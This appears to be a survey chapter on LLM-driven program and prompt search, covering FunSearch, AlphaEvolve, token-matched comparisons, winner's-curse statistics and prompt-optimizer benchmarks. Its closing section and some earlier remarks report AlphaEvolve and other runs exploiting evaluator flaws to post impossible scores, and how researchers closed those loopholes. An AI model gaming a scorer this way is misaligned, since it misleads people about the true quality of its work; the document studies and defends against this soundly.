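In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analyzed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini. A proposal from an evolutionary system used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt contains the current program and others from the archive. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing the two methods at the same number of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

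Oved and colleagues gave sampling the same number of tokens as evolution and removed programs that had exploited flaws in the evaluators. Evolution then beat sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It won by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. The researchers think a good Heilbronn program can be improved many times in a row, while on the other tasks a new attempt is nearly as good as an edit.

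The model matters as well as the task. On a task about sending data between cloud regions, evolution beat sampling by more than 50 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but there was almost no difference with GPT-5 mini. The gap would probably grow with a larger budget. The researchers ran out of samples at about a fifth of the budget the evolutionary runs had used, so the comparison stopped there. Evolution was still improving at that point, while the last doubling of the number of samples had raised sampling's best score by 0 to 4 percent.

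These studies compare sampling with systems that have many parts, so they can't show which part is useful. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) tests the parts separately. Each method got 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, about four dollars' worth, on each of the 40 ALE-Bench problems. In refinement, the model repeatedly revises one program after seeing its scores and errors on public test cases. FlashEvolve, the paper's own method, adds rules for building on the best program, stopping when progress stalls, and restarting with a different algorithm.

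| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, their adaptation | 27 | 1402 |
| AIDE, their version | 47 | 1429 |
| One long refinement chain | 36 | 1458 |
| Refinement in short attempts, each from scratch | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

Short refinement attempts beat best-of-N by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158. FlashEvolve's additional rules produced no measurable gain. ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because its archive filled almost half of each prompt used to write one, but this only partly explains its low score. With twice the tokens, it tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve had, and still scored 108 points lower.

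The advantage of refinement over sampling is less certain elsewhere. On ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, best-of-N scored 75.2, while the short refinement attempts scored 73.2. With Gemini 3 Flash, all five methods that Xu and colleagues tried scored within 42 points of each other on ALE-Bench.

The cost of the evaluator also changes the calculation. Let c be the cost of writing a candidate and e the cost of evaluating it. A budget B then pays for

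$$N = \frac{B}{c+e}$$

candidates. Suppose an independent sample costs 1 cent to write and an evolved candidate costs 6 cents. If evaluation is free, $600 buys 60,000 samples or 10,000 evolved candidates, so an evolved candidate has to be about six times as likely to succeed. If each evaluation costs $1, the same money buys 594 samples or 566 evolved candidates, and an evolved candidate needs to be only 5 percent more likely to succeed. Long prompts and careful diagnosis are therefore much easier to justify for a laboratory experiment than for a script that runs in a second.

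For a new task with an evaluator that is quick to run, the user can start with best-of-N and record the best score after each doubling of N. If the score is still rising, more samples may be enough. If it has leveled off below the target, the user can next try refining one program with its errors in the prompt, which is easy to set up. An archive or a tree is worth adding only if it beats this refinement with the same number of tokens and evaluations.

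## What changes when the text is a program?

In the last section, the user wanted the contest programs themselves, but a program can also be a way to produce something else, such as a packing of circles, a graph or a list of numbers. The user can ask the model for code that produces the object, run the code, and keep only the output. Searching over such programs often succeeds where the same model fails to write the answer directly.

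### One packing, written two ways

One example task is to place ten circles in a square with sides of length 1, where the circles may not overlap or stick out and the score is the sum of their radii. A candidate written as an answer is a list of 30 numbers that gives the x, y and radius of each circle. An obvious first try puts nine circles of radius 1/6 in a 3 × 3 grid and a small tenth circle in one of the gaps.

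A model that writes out the circles' positions and radii as decimals has to round. If it writes 1/6 as 0.1667, the first two circles in a row have their centers at 0.1667 and 0.5, which are 0.3333 apart, but their radii add up to 0.3334. The circles overlap, so a strict evaluator rejects the whole candidate.

The same arrangement takes three lines of code:

```python
grid = [1/6, 1/2, 5/6]
centers = [(x, y) for x in grid for y in grid] + [(1/3, 1/3)]
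radii = largest_radii(centers)
```

The function in the last line calls a standard linear programming solver, which finds the best radii for the given centers:

$$\max \sum_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i + r_j \le d_{ij}, \quad 0 \le r_i \le w_i$$

Here d is the distance between two centers and w is the distance from a center to the nearest wall. The program scores 1.569. Apart from tiny rounding errors in the solver, it can't produce an overlap, whatever centers it receives.

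Suppose the next candidate moves the middle circle 0.01 to the right. If the candidate is a list of numbers, the move creates an overlap, and the candidate is useless unless the model also corrects a radius. If the candidate is a program, its solver adjusts the radii and the score falls by at most 0.01, so the score reflects how good the move was.

Another program could shift all the centers at random, recompute the radii, keep any change that improves the result, and repeat until its time runs out. If each trial takes a millisecond, the program could run 100,000 trials in 100 seconds after a single call to the language model. The stronger model in Gupta and colleagues' tests with 26 circles wrote programs of this kind.

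### Short descriptions of large objects

Georgiev and colleagues give another reason to search over code, which is that writing out a solution directly can be error-prone. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links. A model that lists them one by one has 1,225 possible pairs to choose from, and a single wrong pair almost always creates a triangle.

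A program of a few lines can also build the whole graph from a short rule. It starts with five pentagons and five pentagrams, each with its corners numbered from 0 to 4 around the circle. It then joins corner j of pentagon h to corner h·i + j of pentagram i, where h·i + j is replaced by its remainder after division by 5.

Many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions like this, while the mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search often don't. A search among short programs may therefore skip many of the traps. Several programs can also produce the same object, which gives the search more than one way to find it. Georgiev and colleagues offer this argument as a possibility. It doesn't apply to some of the best objects, which have no pattern, so for those they let the model write programs that search, like the last circle program.

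### FunSearch

FunSearch, from late 2023, was an early success for this approach in mathematics. One of its targets was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be. For n = 8, there are 6,561 strings to choose from.

The user supplies a fixed program that goes through the strings in some order and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The model writes only the function that sets the order by giving each string a priority. Because the fixed program enforces the rule, any function that runs yields a valid cap set. A function that prefers strings without a 2 yields the 256 strings made of 0s and 1s, because three such digits add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal.

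FunSearch stores every working function with its score. At each step it draws two functions from the same island, favoring higher-scoring ones, and puts them in the prompt in order of score as versions 0 and 1. The prompt ends with the first line of version 2, and the model writes the rest. The evaluator runs the new function and discards it if it crashes or takes too long. Otherwise the function joins the island and can be drawn for later prompts. The model was a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, and its prompt contained little besides the earlier functions.

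*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the search found a cap set of 512 strings for n = 8, while the largest known before had 496. The search also found rules for online bin packing that beat two standard ones. Anyone can check the 512 strings, so the cap set would stay a valid example even if somebody found a larger one.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind kept the basic loop for AlphaEvolve in 2025 but gave the model much more to read and much more code to change. One round works like this:

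1. The user has supplied a function that scores programs and a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change. The start can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.
2. A database picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration. It uses islands, and it is partly modeled on MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind so that unusual ones survive.
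3. The system assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and outputs, and any background the user has provided, such as a research paper. The model also writes some of the instructions itself, and the system evolves those separately.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program on easy tests first and goes on to harder ones only if the results are promising. It can afford about 100 hours of computing for a single candidate.
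6. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The user can have each program scored on several measures at once. Google DeepMind found that this often helped even when only one measure mattered, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures differ in structure and so give the model more varied examples.

#### Forty-eight multiplications

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that needs 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers, and so also for ordinary ones. The entries of a 4 × 4 matrix can themselves be matrices, so the saving repeats at every level. For matrices with N rows, the number of multiplications is

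$$48^{\log_4 N} = N^{\log_4 48} \approx N^{2.792}$$

compared with about N^2.807 for Strassen's method. With N = 1,024 that is about 10 percent fewer. Other known methods have much lower exponents, but they pay off only at impractically large sizes.

The model improved an ordinary numerical optimizer in 15 successive edits, and the improved optimizer found the 48 products. The edits included adding random noise and a penalty that pushes the numbers toward whole and half values. The evaluator rounds the numbers to such values before it checks a method, so the check is exact.

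The score combined the lowest number of multiplications a program reached with the share of random starts that reached it. Most edits would not have changed the lowest number, but an edit could still raise the score by making the program reach that number more reliably.

AlphaEvolve ran on 54 matrix sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method on 38, improved on it for 14, and fell short on the other two.

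#### Do the records still stand?

Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics, nearly all of which involve finding the best possible object by some measure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object on about 75 percent of them, and many of those objects are probably already optimal. It found a better one on about 20 percent, though most of the improvements were small.

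| Problem | Better | Before | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing hexagons into a hexagon | lower | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.5% |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 0.3% |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 0.2% |
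| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.06% |

Runs by Gideoni and colleagues have since beaten at least three of AlphaEvolve's records: the packing of 26 circles, the arrangement of 16 points and the uncertainty inequality. They fell far short of its kissing number. *CodeEvolve* (October 2025) reported that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. In April 2026, the *Lectures* still gave 48 multiplications as the record for the 4 × 4 matrices.

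If a $20 search can beat a record, the record was probably easy to improve with any reasonable method, so AlphaEvolve's count of new records is better evidence of its breadth than of how difficult each problem was.

#### Evolution switched off

Google DeepMind also removed parts of the system to measure what they contributed. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time, so this was a form of independent sampling. This version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers with the same amount of computation. Leaving out the background information also worsened results, as did using only the small model on the matrix task.

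The charts average three runs per target. The matrix result took 15 edits that build on each other, and a sampler would have to write all of them at once. This may be why the charts seem to contradict the studies in which simple sampling kept up with evolution. The comparison also left out the short refinement attempts that did best in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

#### Programs that can't break the rules

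The fixed part of the code can guarantee valid results outside mathematics too. In Google's data centers, a scheduler uses a short function to rank the machines that have room for each incoming job. AlphaEvolve evolved only that function, so a bad candidate could waste capacity but couldn't assign a job to a full machine. The evolved function has four terms and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the data centers' computing capacity. Google preferred it to a neural network because engineers can read and debug it.

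### Sixty-seven problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It found the best known answers in most cases, improved on several, and failed to match them in others.

In search mode, which was used for most problems, each candidate is a program that has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Its score is the score of the object it returns. Programs that make large changes tend to score best early in a run, and programs that make small refinements tend to score best later. Several programs in succession often contribute to the final object. Anyone can check that object, even if it may not be possible to explain how the programs found it.

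In the harder generalizer mode, the program has to work for problems of every size. One example takes place on a p × p × p grid of points that wraps around at the edges, where p is a prime number. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the task is to make it small. AlphaEvolve found a rule that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with

$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

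points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier result had the same two leading terms and a less precise remainder. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, then proved the formula, and AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

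Oddly, the generalizer mode worked better with less information. The model was more likely to write a rule that held for all sizes when it was given good solutions only for small ones.

#### The value of a hint

A related problem asks for a small set of points in a plane of q² points, and the best known sets leave out roughly q^(3/2) of them. At first, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then ran it again and told it in the prompt that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately found much smaller sets, and eventually several of the best known size.

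They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. These observations fit the earlier experiments on prior knowledge and make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the search.

The choice of model mattered less on easy problems. For the first autocorrelation inequality, a model that cost 15 to 30 times less per token needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, so it was much cheaper overall. It beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On the harder problem of small point sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that included some calls to a weaker model sometimes beat runs that used only strong models, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas were more varied.

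#### Which problems resisted

AlphaEvolve struggled when the score did not rise gradually. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score that counts the touching cylinders stays the same while two separated cylinders move closer together. The search did better with a score based on the distances between cylinders.

The method also finds examples, which can answer only part of many questions. The first autocorrelation inequality problem is to find the largest constant C for which a certain inequality holds for every non-negative function. A single function can prove an upper bound on C. One simple function gives a bound of 1.571, which mathematicians once thought was the exact value, and AlphaEvolve found one that lowers the bound to 1.5053. The best lower bound before the study was 1.28, and raising it requires an argument that covers all functions.

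Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that current mathematics could already reach with enough patience, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They also saw it exploit loopholes in the evaluators.

Setting up a problem usually took them at most a few hours, but others have found it harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months adjusting their goals and scores, work it calls "intentmaking", before the system produced valid solutions. In *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), AlphaEvolve gave weaker bounds than an earlier paper and was sensitive to how the researchers defined the score. They gave it very little computing power, at most two minutes per program.

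### How rugged is the space of programs?

A program that always produces a valid answer can still be hard to improve. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, mapped the programs that one evolutionary system wrote for six tasks, with up to 2,000 per run. They tested six models, all now outdated, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. Each point on the map is a program, with lines to the programs the model wrote from it.

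The maps were rugged, with many local optima of similar quality, especially for the routing and packing tasks. Still, on most of those tasks, about 80 percent of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. But on a task that asks for a formula for bacterial growth, 98 percent were far from the best one, since changing one term or constant can ruin a formula. Almost all programs that steer a toy car up a hill either failed or did very well.

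The 80 percent figure makes the result look a little better than it is, because Liu and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best program had 0 and the worst had 1. On that scale, one terrible program is enough to push all the others into the best fifth. The maps also contain only what these models wrote from these prompts, so they describe the part of the space a language model tends to visit.

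Still, the results suggest that program search will be easy when most programs are decent and many different ones are nearly as good as the best. Simple sampling should then do well, because it hardly matters which local optimum the search reaches. If almost all programs are far from the optimum, the search needs either a strong prior or a score that guides it.

### A single prompt, late 2026

The systems above all depend on an outer program that stores candidates and chooses what the model sees next. In 2026, reasoning models began to solve open mathematical problems without one. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at equal distances. The computer scientist Cal Newport noted that the model worked by thinking out loud at length, which gives it something like a memory, in comments published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's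 latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026). Ten more results followed in August, and finding them took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. The manuscripts completely solve 63 percent of the problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42 percent. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts.

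Unlike AlphaEvolve's results, most of these are not counterexamples. Of the 372 results, 294 are of other kinds, mostly general proofs, which FunSearch left out of scope. An outer loop that ranks candidates by score gets little guidance until a proof is finished, but a reasoning model can write a partial argument, find a gap and try another approach without any score.

Search may still be necessary, since a model that reasons for hours may try and discard many ideas inside one response. It is hard to tell how many, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. The three hours also leave out the time spent on failed attempts. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so if the failures took as long as the successes, it spent about 32 hours for each problem it solved or partly solved.

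One of the most important results, a partial step toward proving the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

The release also doesn't compare its results with those of a loop. Nobody has published a test of the same model on the same problems, once with a single prompt and once inside a system like AlphaEvolve. The 78 counterexamples are the closest to what AlphaEvolve does, since each is an object with a required property, but the release doesn't show whether a loop would have found them sooner or more cheaply.

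An outer loop has the most room to help on problems that have no known optimum and a score that is exact and quick to compute. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the product especially for NP-hard optimization. Even on these problems, the loop's advantage may depend on the model, as it did in the cloud-routing test by Oved and colleagues. The kissing number in 11 dimensions would be a good problem for repeating that test with a model from late 2026, because counting spheres would show clearly which method did better.

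## How much of a measured improvement is real?

Most scores in this field are estimates, though some, such as a count of spheres, are exact. A prompt that answers 78 of 100 questions correctly may be 78 percent accurate, or it may be 70 percent accurate and have been tested on an easy sample. Searches make the second case common because they score many candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

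### The winner's bias

Suppose 20 prompts are all truly 70 percent accurate, and each answers its own 100 questions. The standard error of a score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 points. A score is then roughly 70 + 4.6z, where z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. The best score depends on the largest of the 20 draws. On average, the largest of N draws is

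$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z. Any of the N draws can be the largest, which gives the factor N, and the other N − 1 must fall below it. For 20 draws the integral is 1.87, so the best prompt will appear about 1.87 × 4.6 = 8.6 points better than it is. With 1,000 questions per prompt, the standard error is 1.45 points and the overestimate falls to about 2.7 points.

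Adding prompts inflates the winner only slowly. For any positive t,

$$e^{t\,e_N} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max_i z_i}\right] \le N e^{t^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upward, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all N. Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 ln N) gives e_N ≤ √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly with N. With 1,000 equally good prompts, the exact value of e_N is 3.24, so on 100 questions the winning prompt scores about 15 points too high. Halving this overestimate takes four times as many questions.

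Real searches usually test every prompt on the same questions, which reduces the illusory improvement. An easy sample raises all the scores, so this part of the luck cancels out when the winner is compared with the starting prompt. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the illusory improvement is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, it falls from 8.6 points to 4.3.

Real differences among the prompts also change the picture. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation τ, the winner leads the average prompt by e_N√(τ² + σ²), and the real share of that lead is

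$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If τ is also 4.6 points, the best of 20 prompts leads by about 12 points, and half of the lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a correction that multiplies each accepted gain by a factor estimated from the loop's own scores. The correction removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs, but errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points remained within individual settings because all the candidates shared them. For example, if the questions happen to suit long answers, every prompt that asks for long answers looks better than it is.

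An inflated score can also block later progress. Suppose greedy search has kept a prompt that answered 78 of 100 questions correctly, though its true accuracy is 70 percent. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 75 percent will beat that score only about one time in five.

A validation set doesn't remove the bias if the search uses it to pick the winner, which is how the search for agent scaffolds selected some that had scored well by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns that repeatedly querying the same validation data can invalidate the usual error margins.

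### The best of 36 prompts

Researchers can run several optimizers several times, score all the final prompts on the test set and report the best, which selects a winner even after each search has finished. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured how much of a gain reported this way chance alone would produce.

One study measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. The optimizers, which included Automatic Prompt Engineer, ProTeGi, EvoPrompt and GEPA, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write prompts for Gemma 3 12B, which did the tasks. Two of the tasks asked whether a comment is toxic. The groups were eight identities that a comment may mention in CivilComments, and six languages in the multilingual set. The third task, MultiNLI, asked whether one sentence contradicts another, in ten genres of text.

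To find the chance baseline, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 samples with replacement from the test examples. For each sample, they calculated every prompt's gain over the starting prompt, then subtracted that prompt's gain on the original test set. This simulates the case where no prompt is better than the starting prompt. The largest of the N remaining gains is the winner's gain from luck in that sample, and the baseline is the average of these largest gains over all samples. Scoring every prompt on the same sample preserves the correlation between their scores. The table gives gains in percentage points.

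| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Exceeded by chance 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Only the gain on MultiNLI held up. On CivilComments, the best of the 36 prompts gained less than luck alone would give on average. Many of the prompts made the model stricter or more lenient, but none significantly raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless comments) over the whole test.

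In the multilingual result, the worst-group score understates a real improvement in Amharic. Amharic was the worst language with the starting prompt, at 72.1 percent, and one GEPA prompt raised it by a significant 6.1 points. But German was the worst language with the new prompt, at 74.5 percent, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points.

Splitting the test into groups also makes it less sensitive, because each group has fewer examples. Marchenko and Somov found that 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt on MultiNLI as a whole. They then divided the same examples at random into ten groups and looked at the worst one, where no prompt was significantly better, although the predictions and the size of the improvements had not changed.

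Four prompts significantly improved the group that started out worst, two for Amharic and two for one genre of MultiNLI. The researchers ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and none of the gains held on either model. Both MultiNLI prompts did significant harm on GPT-4o-mini. These losses suggest that the prompts had adapted to Gemma's particular mistakes, since prompts that had only been lucky picks should have made little difference on a new model. Four prompts are a small sample, however, and GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B helped GPT-4.1 Mini in the earlier comparison.

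### A loss that came from the output limit

Measured losses can mislead too. A prompt usually states several requirements, while the optimizer's score covers only one. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) examines what happens to the others. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests before the main runs.

The starting prompt asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer HotpotQA questions with only a JSON object (a block of text in a fixed, machine-readable format). The object had to give an answer of at most 20 words and cite the paragraphs that supported it. If the text did not contain the answer, the model had to say so. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad received only one score, exact match, which is the share of answers identical to the reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the new prompts for all three.

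All three optimizers raised exact match by 21 to 34 points, but by the preregistered measure they also raised the share of responses with invalid citations by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Han and Kim noticed that violations of the requirements rose and fell together across runs, which suggested a common cause. The optimized prompts had led the model to reason before writing the JSON object, and the experiment cut every response off at 200 tokens. Many responses therefore ended before the object began, and the preregistered rule counted each of them as violating every requirement. All 1,629 unreadable responses were exactly 200 tokens long.

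The researchers reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The figures are percentages, and the citation figures are changes from the starting prompt.

| | Limit | Start | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
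| Invalid citations | 200 | | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With the longer limit, the damage to citations disappeared and MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest. The second run was not preregistered, but it changed only the limit, so it is good evidence that the shorter limit caused both problems. The gains seem to come largely from letting the model reason before it answers. Wrong labels hardly affected this kind of general advice in the earlier experiment.

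A smaller problem was that between 26 and 62 percent of the responses still put reasoning before the JSON object, although nearly all the optimized prompts kept the instruction to output nothing else. Software that accepts only pure JSON would reject these responses. The starting prompt did no better by that standard, because its responses usually wrapped the object in formatting marks, but a program can easily strip those off.

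Han and Kim also tried two safeguards at the 200-token limit. The first rejected any new prompt that broke more requirements than the old one. On HotpotQA it rejected every candidate, which erased the whole gain. The second gave zero points to any output that broke a requirement. GEPA and TextGrad then produced more valid JSON, but exact match fell by 6 points for GEPA and 14 for TextGrad. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time, probably because nearly all outputs scored zero and gave the search little guidance.

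### Which models gain, and what carries over?

Prompt optimizers may help one model and do nothing for another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested six optimizers on eight models. Each model had to solve chess puzzles from a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the reference. The search used 559 puzzles and the test used another 559. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new prompts. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

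| Model | One-line instruction | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 (GEPA) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) |

Four models improved significantly: Flash Lite, DeepSeek, Qwen and Jev, a model that only chooses among listed options. SIMBA, which derives rules and examples by comparing successful and failed attempts, gave Flash Lite the largest gain, 7.6 points. No optimizer raised Luna's average, and one that only adds solved examples lowered it from 31.7 to 23.2.

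The last column reports the best of six results, selected on the test puzzles, so it slightly overstates the optimizers' performance. The significance tests compared repeated runs on the same 559 puzzles, so they account for randomness in the search and the answers but not in the choice of puzzles. DeepSeek's gain of 1.8 points amounts to ten puzzles. Lesort and colleagues also used each optimizer's recommended settings instead of equal budgets, so the results don't show which method is most efficient.

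Optimized prompts gave mixed results when transferred to other models. The researchers took one optimized prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the seven other models, for 49 pairs in all. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs and fell in 16. The prompt for Jev, one of the weakest models, improved accuracy on all seven others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The prompt that gave Flash Lite its large gain lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The prompts that produce the largest gains on one model may therefore be the wrong ones to reuse on others.

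Better puzzle solving did not clearly lead to better play. The three strongest of the models that had improved on puzzles played games of up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish, from ten starting positions. None made significantly better moves with its optimized prompt. With the optimized prompts, DeepSeek was checkmated in 6 of 30 games instead of 9, and Qwen in 9 instead of 14. The average quality of the models' moves varied so much between runs that the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

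### Which edits help which tasks?

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in the logs of past searches to learn which changes to a prompt cause gains. Their main data were 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2, each with the change in accuracy from the first to the second. For each kind of edit, they compared the pairs that contained it with those that didn't, weighting the pairs so that both groups started from similar prompts.

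Four associations survived a correction for testing many combinations.

| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | arithmetic word problems | −10.3 points |
| Asks for a brief or simple answer | logic | −8.3 points |
| Adds redundant or irrelevant information | step-by-step procedures | −6.0 points |
| Asks the model to monitor its own reasoning | step-by-step procedures | +6.2 points |

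A request for brevity could plausibly hurt performance by cutting short reasoning that the model needs. But the data are observational, and Gong and Wen acknowledge that optimizers tend to add reminders after a prompt has failed. The reminders may therefore be a sign that the search was already going badly, not the cause of the loss. The arithmetic result also comes mainly from one data set, MultiArith, where the difference before weighting was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K.

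The third association is doubtful. It relies on GPT-4o's ratings of how much redundant information each prompt contained, which the researchers checked independently using word count. That check pointed in the opposite direction, since edits that lengthened the prompt were associated with a gain of 9.7 points on the same tasks. Deleting a suspect sentence and rerunning the prompt on fresh questions gives better evidence about that sentence.

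### Loopholes in the evaluator

Luck fades when a candidate takes the test again, but an error in the evaluator does not. Let q(x) be the true quality of candidate x and e(x) the evaluator's error, so that the score is

$$s(x) = q(x) + e(x)$$

Retesting a candidate gives a new value of e(x) if the error is random noise, but the same value if the error comes from a flaw in the scoring code. Fresh questions scored by the same code won't reveal the flaw. The search can exploit it even if the proposer has no information about it, because selection keeps high-scoring candidates and the next round builds on them. The search therefore moves toward candidates that the evaluator scores too highly.

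In one of several cases that Georgiev and colleagues describe from their work with AlphaEvolve, the score was one integral divided by the square of another, and the evaluator estimated both numerically. If such an evaluator measures a curve's height only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, it misses the area under tall spikes between those points, and dividing by the square of that underestimate gives a score that is too high. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a very irregular function of this sort, with a score above 0.411, which mathematicians had already proved impossible. In later problems, the researchers allowed only step functions with fixed step sizes, which cannot have spikes that the evaluator misses.

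Another task was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain at each density of links. The program returned 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. The true curve consists of arches, so a straight line between two points on the same arch runs below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, and the measured area was smaller than the area under the true curve.

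To close the loophole, the researchers used the known fact that the curve never falls as the density rises and its slope never exceeds 3. The curve therefore can't lie above a horizontal line drawn to the left from any of the points, or above a line of slope 3 drawn to the right. The new score was the area under all of these lines, which can't be smaller than the area under the true curve. After this change, AlphaEvolve's points converged to the correct solution.

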